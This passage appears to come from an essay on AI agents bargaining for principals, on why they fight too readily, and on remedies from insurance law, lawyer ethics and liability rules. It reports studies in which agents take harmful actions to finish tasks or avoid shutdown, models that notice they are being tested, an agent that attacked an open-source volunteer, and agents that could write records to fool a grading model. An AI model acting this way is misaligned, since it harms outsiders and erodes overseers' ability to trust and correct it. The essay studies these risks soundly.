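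*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether it matters who bears the consequences, but its experiment was less controlled. It gave agents dilemmas in which a harmful action would help them do their task or avoid being shut down. The agents ended with the harmful action in 70.3% of runs when the prompt held nobody liable. This fell to 57.6% when the agent was liable and rose to 76.9% when the user was.

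This result is what we would expect if agents take more risks at other people's expense. However, the prompt that made the agent liable also threatened it, so the total cost wasn't held constant. An agent could also have taken the user's acceptance of liability as permission to go ahead. The result is also weak evidence about bargaining, because there was no opponent to settle with.

### Does a cost in a prompt work as a cost?

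If deducting the loss from a model's score did not change its behavior, the model could have been loyal to its principal or ignored the score.

In an experiment with 240 runs and two models, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) found that adding incentive wording to prompts had no detectable effect on whether agents completed their tasks. A policy that changed the resources the agents could use raised success on the hardest type of task from 60% to 100%. Su concludes that an incentive has to change what an agent can do or receive. But better resources would help an agent whatever its motives, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents were responding to a reward.

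*How to Count AIs* (2026) takes the opposite view, that competent AI agents will respond to legal penalties even if nobody trained them to, provided the penalty helps or hinders the agent's goals and the agent knows about it. A deduction from the delegate's score meets this condition only if the delegate has made the score one of its goals. Malenfant's results suggest that some models do so readily.

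Models may also react to how large a number looks. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes repeated games in which the experimenters multiplied all the payoffs by 10 or 0.1. This change should make no difference to a player who only wants the best result. OpenAI's GPT-4o became more selfish when the numbers were smaller, while Mistral Large tended to become more selfish when they were larger. The 100-point experiment should therefore be repeated with 10 and 1,000 points.

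The model may also be acting out a role. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) gave four small open models a complete table of payoffs in games about environmental policy. In some scenarios, polluting gave each player the highest payoff. Models given a role, such as industrialist or activist, almost never reached the outcome that the payoffs favoured. Without a role, the two Qwen models reached it in 65% to 90% of cases. Similarly, a model might fight because the prompt calls it a "tough negotiator", or settle because the prompt calls it a "trusted representative". Varying these labels would show whether the charge has the same effect under each.

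The model may also realise that it is in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an Anthropic evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 said it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts. Models may notice more often than they say so, and it is unclear how much noticing affects their behaviour. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found that suppressing such thoughts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made it behave worse. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on open models' answers.

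If a model behaves better in every test, it will fight less under every charge, but comparing charges may still be informative. The bigger danger is that the charge itself reveals that the scenario is a test. A prompt saying that the principal will lose 10 points in a fight and the delegate will lose none sounds like a test of selfishness.

### Building the cost into training

The experimenter could also set the delegate's share of the loss through training. They would train three copies of a model on the 100-point game, deducting 0%, 50% or 100% of the principal's loss from each copy's reward. All three would then bargain under identical instructions that didn't mention a score, so the prompt couldn't explain any difference between them. The instructions also wouldn't need a suspicious sentence about who bears the loss.

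Training can change how models treat each other. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open language models to maximise their own payoffs in three two-player games. The models started out cooperative but became greedy in all three games without being told to. A model that settles when it reads about a cost in its prompt might therefore behave differently after training on a reward that leaves the cost out.

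Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, redistributed rewards among agents during training without changing the total. Each agent kept a share of its own reward and divided the rest among the others, so it bore part of the harm it did to them. In a game where seven agents harvested apples, the group's total reward averaged 208 when each agent kept 46% of its own reward, and 540 when it kept 29%. Lowering the share further brought no clear improvement.

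This is probably the best evidence that making the decider bear the consequences changes what it learns to do. But the agents were small neural networks that couldn't talk or sign agreements, and they shared gains as well as losses. Willis and colleagues also lowered the share each agent kept gradually during a single long training run, so the agents that kept less had also trained for longer.

A training experiment on fights would need a fixed program as the opponent, at least at first. If two delegates trained together, each would adapt to the other, and a change in the number of fights could come from either one. The experimenter would also have to train several copies of the delegate under each penalty for fighting, since two runs with the same reward can produce different behavior.

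Even a clear result would leave some doubt about the delegate's motive. A copy trained without any deduction might refuse 48 points because it compares 48 with the 50 it would score from a fight, or because it has learned to refuse anything under 50. The experimenter could tell these apart by lowering the delegate's score from a fight to 30. A delegate that compares scores would then accept 48, while one with a fixed habit would still refuse. But accepting wouldn't show whether the delegate wanted a high score or had only learned to calculate like an agent that does.

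## Making delegates count the costs

Someone whose AI agent fights too readily can change which costs the agent counts, take the final decision away from it, or change how they judge its work. They have little reason to do any of this for outsiders, so protecting outsiders requires a fourth remedy, making somebody pay for the harm. The four remedies address different causes of fighting.

| Remedy | Discounted losses | Gambling to reach a pass mark | Deliberately chosen hawk | Harm to outsiders |
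|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give losses the same weight as gains | Works | Works if it replaces the pass mark | Principal will resist | No effect |
| Principal approves refusals and escalation | Works if the principal is well informed | Works | Makes the hawk less convincing | Little effect |
| Judge the decision and not the result | Exposes the problem | Works | No effect | No effect |
| Liability for harm to outsiders | No effect | No effect | Makes some hawks more expensive | Works if the agent's choices respond |

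Insurers and lawyers also decide whether to settle other people's disputes, and American courts have had a long time to work on the problem.

### The insurer's gamble

Suppose a driver has liability insurance with a limit of $100,000, and a man she injured sues her. As is common, her insurer runs the defence and decides whether to settle. Under the *Restatement of the Law of Liability Insurance* (2019), a guide to the law from the American Law Institute, an insurer with the right to defend a case normally directs the whole defence and chooses the lawyer.

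The injured man offers to settle for $100,000. At trial, there is a 50% chance of a verdict of $300,000 and a 50% chance that the driver owes nothing.

| | Insurer pays | Driver pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Trial, driver wins | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Trial, driver loses | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Trial, on average | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |

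Refusing the offer saves the insurer $50,000 and costs the driver $100,000 on average. If she wins, the insurer keeps all the money it would have spent on the settlement, and if she loses, she pays the extra $200,000. Because the insurer gets the whole gain from fighting and bears none of the added loss, its bias ratio is infinite. Leaving legal fees aside, it would refuse this offer even if the driver had a 99% chance of losing.

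American courts deal with this by requiring the insurer to decide as if the policy had no limit. The ALI Adviser's *The Insurer's Duty to Make Reasonable Settlement Decisions* sets out a 2017 draft of the rule, under which the insurer must act as a reasonable insurer would if it bore "the sole financial responsibility for the full amount" of a possible judgment. The final version kept this test, according to Reed Smith's *The new restatement of the law of liability insurance* (2018). An insurer that had to pay everything would compare $100,000 with $150,000 and settle. An insurer that refuses to settle and then loses at trial owes the full $300,000.

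Lawyers often call this the duty to settle, but it doesn't require a settlement in every case. If the driver had only a 20% chance of losing, a trial would cost $60,000 on average, and a reasonable insurer could turn down the $100,000 settlement, even though she would owe $200,000 if she lost. With these numbers, the insurer has a duty to accept once her chance of losing passes one in three.

The best-known case is the Supreme Court of California's *Crisci v. Security Ins. Co* (1967). A stair in Rosina Crisci's apartment building gave way under a tenant, who was left hanging 15 feet above the ground and developed a severe psychosis. Crisci's insurance covered up to $10,000. The insurer's lawyer and claims manager thought a jury would award at least $100,000 if it blamed the fall for the psychosis. The insurer still refused to settle for $10,000, and later for $9,000, even though Crisci offered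 to pay $2,500 of the second amount herself. The jury awarded $101,000. Crisci, a 70-year-old widow, lost nearly everything and attempted suicide.

The last offer would have cost the insurer $6,500. Ignoring legal fees and the smaller claim for physical injuries, an insurer with a $10,000 limit gains by refusing such an offer if the chance of a large verdict is below 65%. An insurer that had to pay the whole verdict should refuse to settle for $9,000 only if the chance is below 9%. A psychiatrist had told the company that it could find 12 psychiatrists out of 24 to support each side. The court made the insurer pay the $91,000 above the limit, plus $25,000 for Crisci's mental suffering.

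The court also considered a simpler rule, under which an insurer that refuses any offer within the limit pays the whole verdict, even if the refusal was reasonable. A calculating insurer would settle the same cases under either rule, because it would compare the offer with the full average loss under both. The simpler rule would also protect the driver after a reasonable refusal, and nobody would have to work out later what the case had been worth. The court saw merit in this rule but left the question open, and according to the 2017 draft, courts have not favoured it.

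### Giving an AI agent the same test

The insurer responds to the duty because it has money to lose. An AI agent usually has none, so either the developer has to put the loss into the training reward or the user has to put it into the instructions. In the refund case with the $500 deposit, an agent with a bias ratio of 4 held out for $525, which was more than the owner would pay. If its reward deducts a full point for every dollar the traveller loses or spends, its minimum falls to $300 and the case settles. If both sides use agents like this and can make enforceable deals that include payments, Jackson and Morelli's result on unbiased peace applies.

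Some losses are hard to count because they have no set price. The agent can look up the court fee, but only the traveller knows what a lost day of work is worth, or whether they hope to rent the flat again next summer. An agent that misses some of these losses will fight too much, even if it gives full weight to the rest.

A developer could also overcorrect. With a bias ratio of 0.5, the refund agent counts each dollar lost as two, and its minimum drops to $0. An owner who recognises the agent can return the deposit, add $10, and save most of the refund she would otherwise have paid. The case never reaches court, so a developer who counted only lawsuits would think the agent was working perfectly. Businesses that deal with thousands of copies of the same agent would soon learn how little it accepts.

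Critics of the insurer's duty have a similar worry. An article in The National Law Review argues that the duty lets claimants raise the settlement value of weak cases, and that the public pays for this through higher premiums. An insurer might overpay if it fears a hostile jury, though it would not if it followed the test exactly.

Some principals will not want balanced weights. A booking platform that profits from a stubborn agent has no reason to change it, unless travellers start using stubborn agents too.

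### Asking the principal first

Lawyers work under a different safeguard. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form, leave the decision to settle with the client. A lawyer must also pass on a settlement offer promptly, unless the client has already said what to accept or refuse. (Liability insurance is the exception, because the policyholder has usually signed this control away. Crisci had her own lawyer, but he did not control the negotiations.)

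If the refund agent had shown the traveller the $620 offer and explained that going to court was worth $500, the traveller would have taken the money. This is true whether the agent was going to refuse because it ignored the fee, had a pass mark to reach or had picked up a habit of sounding tough.

*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America thinks a human should approve money leaving an account. That protects customers from an agent that pays too much. But if an agent needs permission to pay a settlement and not to reject one, it will fight by default when its principal is busy or asleep. To prevent costly fights, the agent should have to ask before it refuses a final offer, ends the talks, files a claim or publishes an accusation. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer, had told it to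 respond without asking.

Approval takes time, and people get tired of giving it. Suppose each question costs the traveller $5 worth of attention. Wrongly refusing $620 costs them $120 on average, so the question is worth asking if there is more than about a 4% chance that the agent is making a mistake. If a wrong refusal costs only $4, the question is never worth asking. Kolt doubts that monitoring can keep up with agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. A person asked fifty questions a day will probably start clicking "approve" without reading.

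As a compromise, the Model Rules suggest giving some answers in advance. The traveller could tell the agent to get as much as it can, but never to refuse a final offer above $200 without asking. Unlike with the pass mark that made it gamble in the weak case, the agent still gets credit for every dollar, and an offer of $390 gives it a reason to consult the traveller rather than sue.

The traveller may still decide badly, because most of the information will come from the agent. If the agent says that the chance of winning is 85% when it is 60%, going to court appears to be worth $750, and the traveller will turn down the $620. Davis's model of the biased intelligence agency has the same weakness. A second agent that had no part in the negotiation could check the estimate, though it might overlook the same things as the first.

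Approval also undermines a hawkish agent, because the owner can wait for the traveller to overrule it. A principal who chose a tough agent to look immovable will therefore want to give up the right to approve, or at least appear to.

### Judging the decision

An agent that refuses a $620 offer and goes to court wins 60% of the time, and a win leaves the traveller with $900 after costs. A traveller who looks only at the result will usually conclude that refusing was clever. Even over ten such disputes, an agent that always refuses has about a 17% chance of earning more than one that always accepts.

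The alternative is to judge whether the choice was good given what the agent knew, as the insurer's duty does. In one of The ALI Adviser's examples, an insurer with a policy limit of $75,000 rejects an offer to settle for $45,000, and the jury awards $175,000. The court looks at the evidence that the claimant had a 30% chance of winning about $150,000, rather than comparing the offer with the verdict. That evidence makes the case worth $45,000, so a jury could find that a reasonable insurer would have accepted the offer.

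Good intentions are not a complete defence. In a variation on the example, the insurer's claims adjuster honestly believed, from long experience, that the claimant would come down to $35,000. The jury could side with the adjuster or still find the refusal unreasonable. In a close case, it may also consider whether the insurer investigated properly and followed its own lawyer's recommendation.

Hindsight is hard to keep out, however. In *Crisci*, the Supreme Court of California allowed the size of the verdict to count as evidence of what the claim had been worth all along. This is useful when there is no better evidence, but it brings back some of the pass mark.

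With an AI agent, a developer can often do better by saving everything the agent knew when it refused, running the same decision a hundred times, and scoring each refusal by its average value. An agent trained on those scores has no reason to gamble on a lucky verdict. But someone still has to estimate the odds, and if another model does it, the agent may learn to write records that make weak cases look strong.

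### Delegates with a reputation to protect

Human delegates sometimes consider the harm a fight would do because it would damage their own careers. In *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), the legal scholars Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argue that lawyers can calm disputes as well as inflame them. A lawyer who charges by the hour profits from a long case. But lawyers also deal with each other repeatedly, while their clients may never meet after the lawsuit.

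Gilson and Mnookin treat many lawsuits as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best if it fights hard, for example by hiding documents, while the other cooperates, but both do badly if both fight hard. Clients who don't trust each other can avoid this by hiring lawyers known to cooperate. Such a lawyer will refuse to cheat for a client, because the lawyer's reputation is worth more than one client's fees. This works only if each side knows whom the other has hired, and if replacing a cooperative lawyer with an aggressive one partway through is costly.

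Although a software agent has no career, the company that sells it has a reputation to protect. If a company's refund agents never overstated a claim or sued after receiving a reasonable offer, owners might offer the agents' users better terms sooner. But users can easily get around this restraint. They can change agents or rewrite the prompt in a minute, whereas a client who changes lawyers loses weeks and pays the new one to read the file. The company would have to stop users from overriding the agent's good behaviour, and users who want a more aggressive agent would then go to another company.

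### Who pays for an AI agent's mistakes in late 2026

No law seems to deal specifically with an AI agent that turns down a good settlement, so the general rules apply. Gabison and Xian explain that American law can hold a principal liable for choosing an agent carelessly or for failing to supervise it. A principal that controls the agent closely enough may also be liable for what the agent does, even if the principal was careful.

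PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit doubts courts will treat an AI system as an independent legal actor. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. The law doesn't create a new right to compensation, and a victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

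The company that makes the software can be liable, as well as the one that uses it. A court let discrimination claims against Workday go ahead on the theory that its AI screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Companies can agree by contract how to split liability between themselves, but Frankfurt Kurnit points out that such contracts don't bind consumers or regulators.

In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive that covers software is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It deals with injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help travellers who paid $10 more for a room because two companies' agents failed to settle.

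American banks have put the risk on their customers. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force since 24 November, lets the bank treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came from the customer. Citi, PNC, Citizens, JPMorgan and Bank of America have taken similar positions, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Citi holds the customer responsible even if somebody hacks the tool, but exempts its own agents from this rule.

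These terms could make an agent's mistake cost a customer much more than a theft. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* lists the caps that a federal rule, Regulation E, sets on customers' liability for unauthorised electronic transfers. A customer who reports a stolen password within two business days owes at most $50. But the caps cover only transfers made by someone without authority. If a customer authorises an agent and it sends $5,000 to the wrong place, the bank can argue that the customer owes all of it.

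That argument looks weaker when a hacker was controlling the agent, and federal law doesn't let a bank's contract take away Regulation E's protection. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect such questions to end up in court. Bank of America told CNBC in October that it was still working out who should be liable for payments an AI agent authorises.

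### When the bill never reaches the agent

Charging the principal for a fight makes a fight less likely only if the charge changes what the agent does. In the dispute between the hotel chain and the booking site, a weekend without the chain's rooms cost the two companies $2,000 and outsiders $20,000. Suppose a new law makes each company pay half of the outsiders' loss. If the agents count this charge, the chain's agent will accept anything above $39,000 and the site's agent will pay up to $61,000. Their 3-point disagreement about the odds, which prevented a deal before, no longer prevents one.

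If nobody tells the agents about the law, they bargain exactly as before and still go to court. The travellers get their money back, but the companies now lose $22,000 between them. A company with hundreds of disputes a year will notice the bills and change its agents' instructions. But a holiday traveller has only one claim every few years, so the bill will arrive too late to change how their agent handles it.

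The bank terms have this problem too. They give customers a strong reason to want a careful agent, but customers can seldom tell which agents are careful and can't retrain the ones they have. Gabison and Xian describe the standard economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply, which here will often be the developer. They add that developers resist this liability because developers can't foresee what users will do with an agent, and so can't price the risk. Citi's exemption for its own agents makes some sense by that principle, since the bank controls that software. The exemption also gives customers a reason to avoid Citi's competitors.

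In Zhang and Xu's model (*Delegation Rights*, 2026), developers invest too little in safety when users have an unconditional right to let agents operate their accounts, because the developers don't bear all the harm their agents cause to others. Zhang and Xu propose certifying agents that meet standards for security, record-keeping and accountability. A platform could not turn away a certified agent merely for being automated, but could still block one that didn't meet the standards. A developer whose agent fell short would then lose business before anyone got hurt, which is a more direct incentive than a lawsuit against a user. The standards would have to cover how the agent handles disputes, since a secure agent can still refuse every reasonable offer.

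Gabison and Xian note that a principal who wants to penalise the agent rather than people must either understand what "motivates" the agent or assume that it responds to the incentives that work on humans. That assumption calls for caution, because Malenfant's results suggest that the same penalty might work on one model and have no effect on another.

Liability also fails when the person who owes the money can't pay or can't be found, as nearly happened with MJ Rathbun's operator. If a user with $2,000 in savings has an agent that does $20,000 of damage, somebody else bears the other $18,000, much as somebody else bears losses above an insurer's policy limit. Compulsory insurance would cover the victims and give insurers a reason to find out which agents start fights and charge their users more.
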